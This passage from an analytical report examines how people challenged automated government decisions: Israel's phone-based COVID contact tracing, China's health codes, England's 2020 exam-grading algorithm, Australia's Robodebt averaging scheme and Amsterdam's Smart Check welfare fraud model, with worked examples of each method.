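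### The government's case for the tool

Israeli officials argued that investigators could not question hundreds of patients quickly enough, and that patients forget where they have been. Patients also cannot name the strangers who sat near them on a bus or in a synagogue. A voluntary phone app would miss many ultra-Orthodox Jews who do not use smartphones. The ministry offered an app, but in one week that summer more people deleted it than installed it.

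The results partly support this argument. Shin Bet had already identified almost 30 percent of confirmed patients as contacts. From July to early September, tracking alone identified 25,432 people who turned out to be infected, about a quarter of all cases. The ministry ordered roughly 19 people into quarantine for each of these cases. The figures do not show how many infections each early quarantine prevented, which is needed to judge whether the ministry quarantined too many people.

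Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz think tracking sent too many people into quarantine, because human investigators found about as many infected people while quarantining fewer than half as many. They also argue that the government relied on tracking instead of investing in investigators. The head of Shin Bet told the auditors that the ministry should greatly expand its questioning of patients and that its appeal system was ineffective. Better questioning could have prevented many mistakes before anyone had to appeal.

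### Limiting and ending the programme

Challenges to the two-metre rule, the length of quarantine and the use of the Shin Bet security service went to parliament and the courts, because call-centre workers could not change them. In March 2020, a parliamentary subcommittee refused to approve the programme without a proper discussion (Cahane, *Who Will Watch the Watchmen?*, 2020). The government instead introduced it overnight by emergency regulations. A lawyer, civil rights groups and others petitioned the Supreme Court, which ruled in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020) that the tracking could continue beyond a short transition only under a temporary law passed by parliament. The journalists' union also won an exemption for its members. Shin Bet could trace an infected journalist's contacts only with the journalist's consent, because the search might expose confidential sources.

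The July law was due to expire on 20 January 2021. Until then, the government had to renew the tracking at least every 21 days, and a parliamentary committee could shorten or reject each renewal. The ministry could use Shin Bet only when there were more than 200 new patients a day. It also had to report every week how many people had appealed, how it had handled the appeals and how many of those appeals had revealed incorrect data about a patient.

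These reports gave parliament information that no individual appellant had, but they were least complete when mistakes were most visible. Agmon's first report left most of the appeal totals blank because the call centres were too busy to compile them. Cahane credits the committee with holding public hearings and improving privacy safeguards, but finds that it focused on whether tracking was necessary and did too little to promote less intrusive alternatives.

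In August the committee's chair, Zvi Hauser, demanded that quarantine be cut from 14 days to 12 as a condition of renewing phone tracking. For the 486,622 people ordered to isolate on the basis of tracking alone, the cut would have saved about 970,000 days of quarantine in total. If 17 percent of them had won appeals on day 7, that would have saved about 580,000 days. The shorter quarantine would also have helped people who never got through to the call centre, though it would have released some infected people earlier.

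The programme continued past its expiry date and was still running in March 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled on it again. The judges feared that an emergency measure was becoming permanent, and considered human contact tracers more effective. From 14 March, the government could use phone tracking only when patients refused to cooperate with contact tracers, according to NPR's *Israel's Supreme Court Ends Spy Agency Cellphone Tracking Of COVID-19 Infections* (2021). The ruling protected people from future orders, but the programme was almost a year old by then, and those who had received a wrong order had long since finished their quarantine.

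### China's health codes

In *Digital Contact Tracing* (2020), Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz place Israel between Asian democracies such as South Korea, where civilian agencies ran the tracking, and China, which made tracking compulsory for everyone. China's health code was a coloured square on a person's phone. Local systems assigned the colour from information such as the person's health declaration, travel history and contact with patients. Green let people move around. In Hangzhou's version, introduced in February 2020, yellow meant seven days of quarantine and red meant 14. Guards and shopkeepers checked the code at stations, offices and shops, so a wrong colour could stop someone from working or travelling before an official contacted them.

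In China, people could dispute the colour of their health code through the app or a local government hotline, and officials could change it. The rules and procedures varied by place, and the authorities did not explain in detail how the systems classified people. As in Israel, someone with a wrong result had to argue against evidence they could not fully see.

Officials could also change the colours for reasons unrelated to the virus. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province travelled to its capital, Zhengzhou, to demand access to their frozen savings. Many had their codes turn red despite having no known exposure to the virus. The city's disciplinary authorities later found that officials had arranged red codes for 1,317 depositors, and punished five officials. A correction procedure designed for faulty data offers little protection here, because the depositor has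 to complain to the same city government that gave the order.

This history may help explain the results of *Power in the Loop* (2026), a study of how people in China judge mistaken health-code decisions. Respondents were asked about quarantine decisions in situations where they were confident they posed no risk. Some descriptions attributed the decision to a big-data model alone, and others to an algorithm with human involvement. Respondents were less likely to call the decision reasonable when officials had taken part, even after accounting for trust in local and central government.

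Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration, a status that can limit access to city services, were more likely to prefer full automation. The study suggests they expected officials to treat them unfairly. Communist Party members were more likely to favour human involvement, perhaps because they expected to benefit from an official's discretion.

The study measures legitimacy by people's willingness to express discontent, so more discontent counts as less acceptance. But people may complain more readily about an official's decision because an official can change their mind, while complaining about a computer's decision seems pointless. If so, human involvement could make a decision look less legitimate in the survey while making people more willing to contest it. The study also did not test whether officials corrected more wrong codes than they created. Its results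 are a reason to doubt that adding an official will reassure people who already expect officials to mistreat them.

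## Exam grades in England and welfare debts in Australia

In Israel, thousands of people won release from quarantine, but the phone tracking that had put them there continued. England, by contrast, abandoned the formula it had used to set exam grades in August 2020, four days after pupils received their results. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded money back from welfare recipients, ran from 2015 to 2019 even though people repeatedly won tribunal cases against it.

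### How England calculated grades without exams

Pupils in England take A-level exams at about 18. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail, and most university offers depend on them. When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the government cancelled the exams and asked the regulator, Ofqual, to arrange grades without them. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked the school's pupils in that subject.

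Ofqual decided against simply using the teachers' grades. According to its report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), those grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so a pupil with a strict teacher would have received a lower grade than an equally able pupil elsewhere.

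Ofqual tested 11 statistical methods and chose one that worked as follows.

1. The exam boards calculated what share of the school's pupils had reached each grade in the subject over the previous three years.
2. They adjusted these shares if this year's pupils had done better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16.
3. They gave out the resulting number of each grade in the order of the teachers' ranking.
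4. They adjusted the grade boundaries nationally to keep overall results close to a prediction for the whole country.

The second step uses this formula for each grade:

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of earlier pupils at the school who reached the grade or a higher one. Under the national pattern, *q* is the share expected from the GCSE results of this year's pupils, and *p* is the share expected from those of earlier pupils. The factor *r* reduces the adjustment if some pupils' GCSE records are missing.

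Grace, an invented example, is one of 20 pupils taking biology at a weak school. Of the 60 who took it in the previous three years, none got an A*, one got an A and 11 got a B. All 60 had middling GCSE results, as do Grace's classmates, but Grace's results put her in the top tenth nationally. Her teachers rank her first and expect her to get an A*.

In an example table that Ofqual provides, 36.1 percent of pupils with GCSE results like Grace's got an A*, compared with 0.5 percent of those with middling results. Her presence therefore raises the expected share of A* grades in a class of 20 by (36.1 − 0.5) ÷ 20, or 1.8 percentage points. With complete GCSE records and before any national adjustment, the top grades come out like this:

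| Grade or higher | Previous three years | Prediction for this year | Number of pupils out of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A* | 0% | 1.8% | 0.36, rounded to 0 |
| A | 1.7% | 5.3% | 1.05, rounded to 1 |
| B | 20% | 23.4% | 4.7, rounded to 5 |

The school gets no A*, so Grace gets its only A. A bigger class would not help her, because her results would still add only 0.36 of an A*. If she had done only moderately well at 16 and improved since, there would be no adjustment. The school would then get no A either, and she would get a B, two grades below her teachers' estimate, which neither calculation uses.

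### Why small classes did better

In a small class, one or two pupils can change the percentages a lot, so Ofqual gave the teachers' grades more weight. It measured size by combining this year's number of pupils, *n*₁, with the total for the earlier years, *n*₂:

*size* = 2 ÷ (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

If the resulting size was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. Above 15, the statistical method alone determined how many of each grade the school got. Between 5 and 15, the weight shifted gradually from the teachers' grades to the statistical method. A school with three pupils a year had a size of 4.5 and kept its teachers' grades. With six pupils a year, the size was 9 and the teachers' grades counted for 60 percent. With ten a year, the size was 15 and the teachers' grades were not used.

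There were good statistical reasons for using teachers' grades in small classes, but this favoured the pupils in them because teachers' grades were generous. Pupils received their teachers' grades in 72 percent of schools that taught Latin and 9 percent of those that taught maths. The share of Latin pupils with an A or A* was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction, while in maths the difference was 0.4 points. Ofqual had considered marking down larger classes to keep the national results level, but rejected this as unfair to the pupils in them.

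The share of A and A* grades rose from 2019 by 4.7 percentage points at fee-paying independent schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Small classes are probably part of the reason for this difference, though changes also differ between types of school in ordinary years. Ofqual's own analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against particular groups of pupils.

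### How accurate the grades were

Ofqual tested the method against the real grades from 2019. The method predicted the exact grade for 68 percent of pupils in history, 61 percent in maths and 50 percent in French. In 51 of 55 subjects, it was within one grade for more than 90 percent of pupils, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries. Ofqual assumed for this test that teachers rank their pupils perfectly, so the real accuracy was probably lower.

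Ofqual argued that this was similar to the accuracy of normal marking, since examiners often disagree about a grade too. The comparison is reasonable for the system as a whole, but a pupil who doubts an ordinary mark can ask someone to look at the exam paper again, which was impossible in 2020 because there were no papers.

The calculated grades were lower than the teachers' in 39.1 percent of cases, or about 281,000 grades, and higher in 2.2 percent. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. Many of the reductions may have been right, because the teachers' grades were too high overall, but nobody could tell which pupils had lost a grade they would have earned.

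### What the public had said, and who could appeal

Ofqual had consulted the public for two weeks in April 2020 and received 12,623 responses, which it discusses in *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020). It asked whether the method should rely more on a school's past results than on teachers' grades, and 54 percent agreed while 33 percent disagreed. Some respondents pointed out Grace's problem, that a school's poor past results could hold back a pupil who might have excelled. Ofqual accepted that its approach "cannot reflect the possibility of individual students doing better or worse" than the statistics predict. It told disappointed pupils that they could take exams in the autumn, which would be too late for most university courses starting that year.

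The consultation therefore revealed the main flaw more than three months before the results. However, the majority in favour is weak evidence of public acceptance. Ofqual was still testing methods, so respondents could not know how many grades would fall, and many people find it easier to support a principle before they see how it affects them.

Ofqual published a film and a factsheet about the method in advance, but said in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that it would withhold the precise details until results day. Exam boards could also investigate a school for malpractice if it inappropriately disclosed its teachers' grades or rankings. Pupils therefore had little information with which to prepare a challenge.

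Pupils could not appeal to an exam board themselves. Under the rules described in Ofqual's *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020), a school could appeal on a pupil's behalf, for example because the board had used the wrong data. A major change in the school's intake could count as wrong data, but Ofqual expected such cases to be exceptional. According to FE Week's *Exams 2020 Ofqual confirms final appeals process for GCSEs and A levels* (2020), a school could also appeal if it had expected its grades to follow a very different pattern from previous years, including for unusually able pupils.

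Grace's school might have won on that last ground, but only if it chose to appeal. *Coronavirus exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020), a legal summary on Mondaq, explains that pupils could appeal within their school if it refused to take up their case, but appeals could not dispute the statistical model. Discrimination was not a ground for appeal, though pupils who suspected it could make a complaint.

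### Four days in August

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. Over the following days they protested outside the education ministry in London and in other cities, while schools and parents complained to politicians and the press. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave in and decided that every pupil would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). In *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, Ofqual explains that the original process "did not command public confidence".

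The decision reversed all 281,000 reductions, whether or not a school had appealed. But it brought back the unfairness that Ofqual had tried to remove, because pupils with generous teachers now did better than those with strict ones. The protesters could show that the method was unacceptable, but they could not work out which grades were right. Ofqual later concluded that any future system of this kind would need to deal better with unusual pupils and do more to win public confidence.

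### How averaging created debts

Robodebt was meant to recover benefits overpaid to people who had earned more than they reported. It covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the public inquiry written by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The scheme relied heavily on a method called income averaging.

A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave totals for the year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, divided the annual total by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

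Suppose Tom has no work for the first half of a year and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight. In the second half, he has a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200 a fortnight. Tom reports everything correctly and receives the correct amount. His income for the year is $26,000, so the department assumes he earned $1,000 every fortnight.

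| During Tom's 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | $600 | $200 |
| Correct benefit in total | $7,800 | $2,600 |

The department therefore claims that Tom owes $5,200. If he had earned $1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, this calculation would be correct. The annual total is the same in both cases, so it can justify asking Tom about his income but cannot prove that he owes anything. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

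Tom had to prove the department wrong. He would need payslips or bank statements, possibly from five years earlier, showing when he had earned the money. In Brazil, Dataprev refused people because of records that were often out of date, whereas the Australian department had no record of what people like Tom had earned each fortnight and used an assumption instead.

Some people could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but did so inconsistently. It also passed some debts to private collectors, who had an incentive to mention the ways the department could enforce payment. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)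 reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and that several people took their own lives while the government pursued them for false debts.

Officials received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. In early 2015 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, repeatedly raised the need to change the law, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The Royal Commission found that the proposal to cabinet was misleading and did not disclose the plan to use averaging.

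### Why tribunal victories left the scheme in place

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn government decisions. Unlike the Brazilian app, it provided genuine human review. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten told parliament that tribunal members had questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions from 2016.

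The reasoning in these decisions applied to everyone with an averaged debt, but each decision cancelled only one person's debt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". Cases at the tribunal's first level were not public, but they would have become public if the government had appealed to the second level. It did not appeal, and the Commission found that this protected the Department of Social Services from bad publicity.

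A department might prefer to accept its defeats quietly because appealing them could put more money at risk. If it issues 1,000 false debts of $2,000 each and ten people appeal and win, it gives up $20,000 and can still demand $1.98 million from the others. Appealing to the second level could win back a few thousand dollars, but it would let the other 990 people learn that their debts may be unlawful.

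Some officials may not have known about the rulings. The New Daily reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read a key ruling. She told the Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 a year per person. The staff had other work, but a few could have looked out for decisions about averaging.

Other safeguards failed besides the tribunal. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also examines government lawyers, the ombudsman and the information commissioner among the checks that might have stopped the scheme.

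### The test case and the class action

Robodebt had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA, but the government kept it for almost three more years. The decisive challenge was Deanna Amato's Federal Court case against her debt, which she brought with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis and announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. The Federal Court outcome was public, so the government could not ignore it as easily as a private tribunal decision.

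A separate class action sought compensation for everyone affected. It was settled in 2021, and people received about $112 million the following year, in addition to refunds of the debts they had paid. The settlement did not take account of evidence that the Royal Commission later uncovered (SBS, 2026). Gordon Legal, the law firm behind the class action, appealed in September 2024.

The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the compensation at $475 million, plus legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered a claim, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average payment would be about $3,800. People who accept a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will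 wait until at least mid-2028, more than a decade after some of the debt letters were sent.

Claimants again had to act to get their money. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told them to register by 6 March 2026 or lose their right to compensation, though the administrators accepted late registrations until May. The scheme had wrongly recovered money from about three times as many people as registered, but some of them may not have been eligible.

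In its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Several aim to stop departments from ignoring tribunal decisions again, for example by bringing important cases to their attention and publishing more decisions. A new body, the Administrative Review Tribunal, replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. But in 2025 the welfare organisation ACOSS said that the government had still not carried out all the recommendations and that alarming flaws remained in the social security system, according to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*. The 2026 settlement provides compensation for old debts, but this does not oblige a department to act on future rulings against it.

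### Why the English method ended so much sooner

English pupils all received their results on the same morning and could compare them with their friends'. Their teachers could compare the whole school's results with the grades they had submitted. This mattered because, as FE Week reports, Ofqual thought that most problems with unusually able pupils would show up only in data for the whole school. A Robodebt letter, by contrast, concerned one person's income from years before. Someone who had lost their payslips might well believe the debt was real, and had no easy way to find others with the same problem.

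Ofqual published its method in full on results day, which also helped, because anyone could see why a strong pupil at a weak school might lose a grade. The Australian government at first concealed its use of averaging even from the cabinet. But critics were attacking Robodebt publicly by the end of 2016, so secrecy does not explain why it lasted until 2019.

Public sympathy probably explains more. Pupils were clearly not to blame for the cancelled exams, whereas a debt letter implied that the recipient had taken money dishonestly. The Australian government also had a financial reason to keep Robodebt, which brought in hundreds of millions of dollars. Raising grades cost the UK government little directly, and the exam boards already had teachers' grades to use instead. The decision in England was also more urgent because university places depended on the grades. Two cases are too few to show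 how much each difference mattered.

Schools had hardly begun to use England's appeal system, so it does not explain the quick result. If the grading method had survived, schools might have won better grades for pupils like Grace while the same calculation continued to hold down other pupils' grades. Australia had the stronger system for individual appeals, but the government did not publish the rulings or apply them to other people. A ruling published in 2016 could have given everyone who later received a debt an argument to use against it.

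### Does protest favour people with connections?

Pupils had teachers, parents and schools to speak for them, and journalists wanted to interview them. Many people who received Robodebt letters were poor and isolated, and some were too distressed to reply. They also suffered more serious harm, since some went without food, yet the remedy came more slowly in Australia than in England. Protest therefore seems to favour people whom the public already listens to.

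In England, though, the reversal mainly helped pupils in larger classes, including those who had never protested. The method had harmed the best-connected pupils less, since independent schools had done well under it and pupils in small classes had often kept their teachers' grades. Individual appeals also favour people with time, documents and help, as the Brazilian cases show.

A more serious problem is that protest depends on people noticing their loss. A pupil whose strict teacher had graded them too low gained nothing from the reversal and may never have known about the loss. A large group can also use protest to defend a rule that harms a smaller group.

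People who are scattered or unpopular need other ways to change a rule. One is a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected, such as Brazil's public civil action. Another would be to require a department that loses a tribunal case about a general rule to publish the decision, and then either appeal or apply it to everyone in the same position. With that requirement, the first person to win a case against an averaged debt could have protected Tom even if he had never opened his letter.

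## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and the council of benefit recipients

Amsterdam showed a planned welfare fraud model to a council of benefit recipients and their advocates about a year and a half before using it. The protests in England and the tribunal cases in Australia came only after a formula had affected people. The council told Amsterdam to stop, but the city tried the model on real applicants in 2023, then abandoned it because the results were poor.

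The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the model, called Smart Check, using code and data the city gave them. Their main article is *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). The statistical analysis is in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports).

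### What Smart Check was meant to do

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can refer it to the enforcement department if it looks suspicious. Investigators there can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced. The investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

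The city started designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It forecast that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Officials also knew that such systems could do serious harm, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

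Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. It scored each application using 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's income, assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy". The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic background. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see which information led to a flag.

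Three employees would then handle a flagged application one after another, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry by the Municipality of Amsterdam in a public register of government algorithms.

1. An enforcement officer checked whether it really needed investigating.
2. If it did, a second officer investigated and recommended a decision.
3. An employee of the income support department made the decision.

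Income support staff could also send an unflagged application for investigation. The city trained staff and wrote instructions to guard against automation bias. These steps gave applicants reasonable protection against a wrong refusal, but less against a needless investigation. Someone who received the benefit after weeks of delay and a home visit would have no refusal to appeal.

### How the city tested and reweighted the model

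The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the habits of the caseworkers who had chosen whom to investigate. More than half of those records concerned people who did need investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that staff had some room to interpret what counted as worth investigating.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Whether the model treated people fairly depended on the measure of fairness, as Lighthouse's figures for the original version show.

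| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, per 1,000 people in the group | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 people in the group | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The second row suggests bias against non-Dutch citizens, who were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged. The third suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch citizen was more often a mistake. The city chose the second measure:

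*burden on a group* = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group

It reasoned that a needless investigation does harm, so each group should bear an equal share. The choice is defensible, but it is a value judgement rather than a technical matter.

By this measure, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few public bodies do before adopting a model. They wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than foreign nationals.

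To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in its training. For example, the records might contain 100 people with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 needed investigating, and 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 did. In the first group, each of the 60 would count as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, which gives a split of 50 and 50. In the second group, each of the 40 who needed investigating would count as one and a quarter and each of the other 60 as five-sixths, which gives the same split. The model is then less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as signs that someone needs investigating.

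The city tried to correct only the model's bias related to nationality. Afterwards, the gap in wrongful flags between the two nationality groups almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that disparity also grew.

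### Who sat on the Participation Council

Dutch law requires municipalities to let benefit recipients advise on welfare policy at an early stage. In Amsterdam, they did so through the Participation Council. Its governing ordinance, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van de Verordening op de Participatieraad* (2015), allowed up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for recipients who spoke for themselves. The rest went to candidates from organisations that represent recipients, including trade unions, with at most one seat per organisation.

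The city's executive, made up of the mayor and aldermen, appointed members from the council's nominations, using a profile the executive had drawn up. Members served for three years and could serve a second term. Some lived on payments from the department they were criticising, and the ordinance required the executive to make sure they did not suffer for it.

The council could advise on any welfare policy, whether or not the city had asked. The head of the welfare department had to keep it properly informed, and the executive had to weigh its advice "expressly" but could reject it. When the city asked for advice, the council had four weeks to give it and could take four more. It could not take up individual cases, which went through the usual complaints and appeals. It could therefore challenge only the rules themselves, something that had worked badly through individual appeals in Brazil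 and Australia.

### What the council objected to

City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and met with the council twice more. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, recalls that the council wanted to know whether the model would help or harm recipients. "Everyone was against it," she told the journalists.

Some of the council's objections concerned errors and bias in the model. In response, the city reduced the number of variables and excluded some that could introduce bias, such as age. It later also tested the model for bias.

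The council also thought that the city should not score applicants at all. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that using an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The council objected and then stopped taking part before the city ran the bias test that revealed the problem with nationality.

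If 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, that would be about 30 in every 1,000. If the city flagged 70, roughly the caseworkers' usual rate, even a perfect model would flag at least 40 people who had committed no fraud. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if unnoticed. In its register entry, the city argued that Smart Check was the more proportionate method because it would lead to fewer needless investigations.

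This was a prediction about the model's performance. If it was right, applicants as a group would face fewer investigations, which is a serious argument for the model. But it did not address the question of principle, which was whether the city should judge people by how others with similar records had behaved. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the project because there was "too much emotion" in the group. Perhaps the council would never have agreed, but that does not weaken its objection.

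Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised both kinds of objection. He said that correcting for nationality could still leave the model unfair to women with a migration background, or to such women in particular neighbourhoods. The city could have tested some of these combinations, but the groups would soon have had too few people to judge. No test could settle his deeper objection, that past data about people cannot justify judging what a citizen will do next.

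Other bodies the city consulted, including its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, approved the project. Members of the elected city council heard about it only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

The Participation Council's view may have been common among recipients elsewhere. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. The prospect of a right to appeal increased their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

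### What happened in the pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The city's register entry dates the pilot to April through July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June through August. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations but flagged more people than before. The applications it flagged were hardly more likely to need investigating than those flagged by caseworkers.

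The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse's analysis found that the model also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

The model probably flagged too many people because most people in its training data had needed investigating, which led it to overestimate how common such cases were. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off above 0.56. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for part of it. For example, if equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men, the gap would be 22 percent. Even an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in six. The measurements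 also depended on staff correctly deciding which flags were wrong.

It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot. If Lighthouse is right, the city had to compare the model's results with those from earlier screening of different applicants.

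De Koning wanted about twelve more months of testing. But he accepted that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate, and the people it flagged now faced real investigations. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm contained "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

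Caseworkers resumed the screening, though the city's own tests had found them to be biased. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council apparently drafted in mid-2024, Groot Wassink says that a second employee checks every decision on an application. He also planned random checks, in addition to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias affects whom staff investigate. By 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

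### The difference between advice and a veto

The pilot's failure ended the project. The council had called for an end in March 2022, but the city worked on Smart Check for another 20 months. Groot Wassink cited the model's bias as the reason for stopping. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept using the system even though the council rejected it on principle. The council's opposition may have made the bad results harder to defend politically, but there is no direct evidence of this.

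As an adviser, the council had to persuade the city to change its own proposal, whereas a veto would have required the city to win the council's consent. This difference matters most when the objection is to the project itself. Advice about bias has a fair chance of success because a developer can remove a variable and keep the project. Officials who have spent years on a project are unlikely to abandon it because an adviser asks them to.

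With a veto, the council would have stopped the project before any applicant faced an investigation because of the model. It could also have negotiated from a strong position. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the paperwork recipients have to provide and officials' distrust of them. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. As advisers, they could only propose these ideas.

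There are good arguments against a veto, however. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam received welfare at the end of 2024, and they had not elected the council's members. Taxpayers have an interest in preventing fraud. A veto could also have harmed some applicants, because a better model might have spared women and Dutch citizens some of the needless investigations that caseworkers began. The executive appointed the members, so a veto would have given it a reason to choose people unlikely to use that power.

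A narrower veto would meet some of these objections. The city could have developed the model and tested it on past applications, but would have needed the recipients' council's consent before scoring anyone whose benefit depended on the result. Alternatively, the elected city council could have been allowed to overrule the recipients, but only by a public vote and with written reasons. Either arrangement would have forced the city to answer the question of principle before the pilot.

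Advice can even help a city defend a project that its advisers oppose. openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel*, a page on how the city involves residents in AI projects, credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the design and use of Smart Check. It adds that the algorithm "was eventually discontinued" but leaves out that the council had asked for this, so a reader could easily take the case as successful cooperation.

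On 12 December 2023, about two weeks after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, the executive proposed abolishing the council of benefit recipients, and the city council agreed in January. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation which found that the recipients' council was not working properly. There is no evidence that the dispute over Smart Check played a part. For the next year, recipients had no standing council, and the city instead consulted organisations that represented them.

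Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor to the Participation Council, with six to twelve members, which also can only advise. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join; the city says this gives other people a turn. The executive chose the first members and appoints an independent chair. City staff give the new council more help, including writing up its advice the way members want. This may make the work easier for people without policy experience, but it also makes them more dependent on the city. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), at least six seats must go to recipients or their organisations, so a full council of twelve can include up to six other people.

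### What outsiders can learn from an algorithm register

The Participation Council learned about Smart Check from city staff. Most other people would have had to find it in the Algorithm Register, a website where Dutch public bodies describe the algorithms they use. The city submitted an entry in spring 2023 that lists the types of data used and the steps taken after an application is flagged. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claims that it assesses applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally. The pilot had contradicted the first claim and cast serious doubt on the second.

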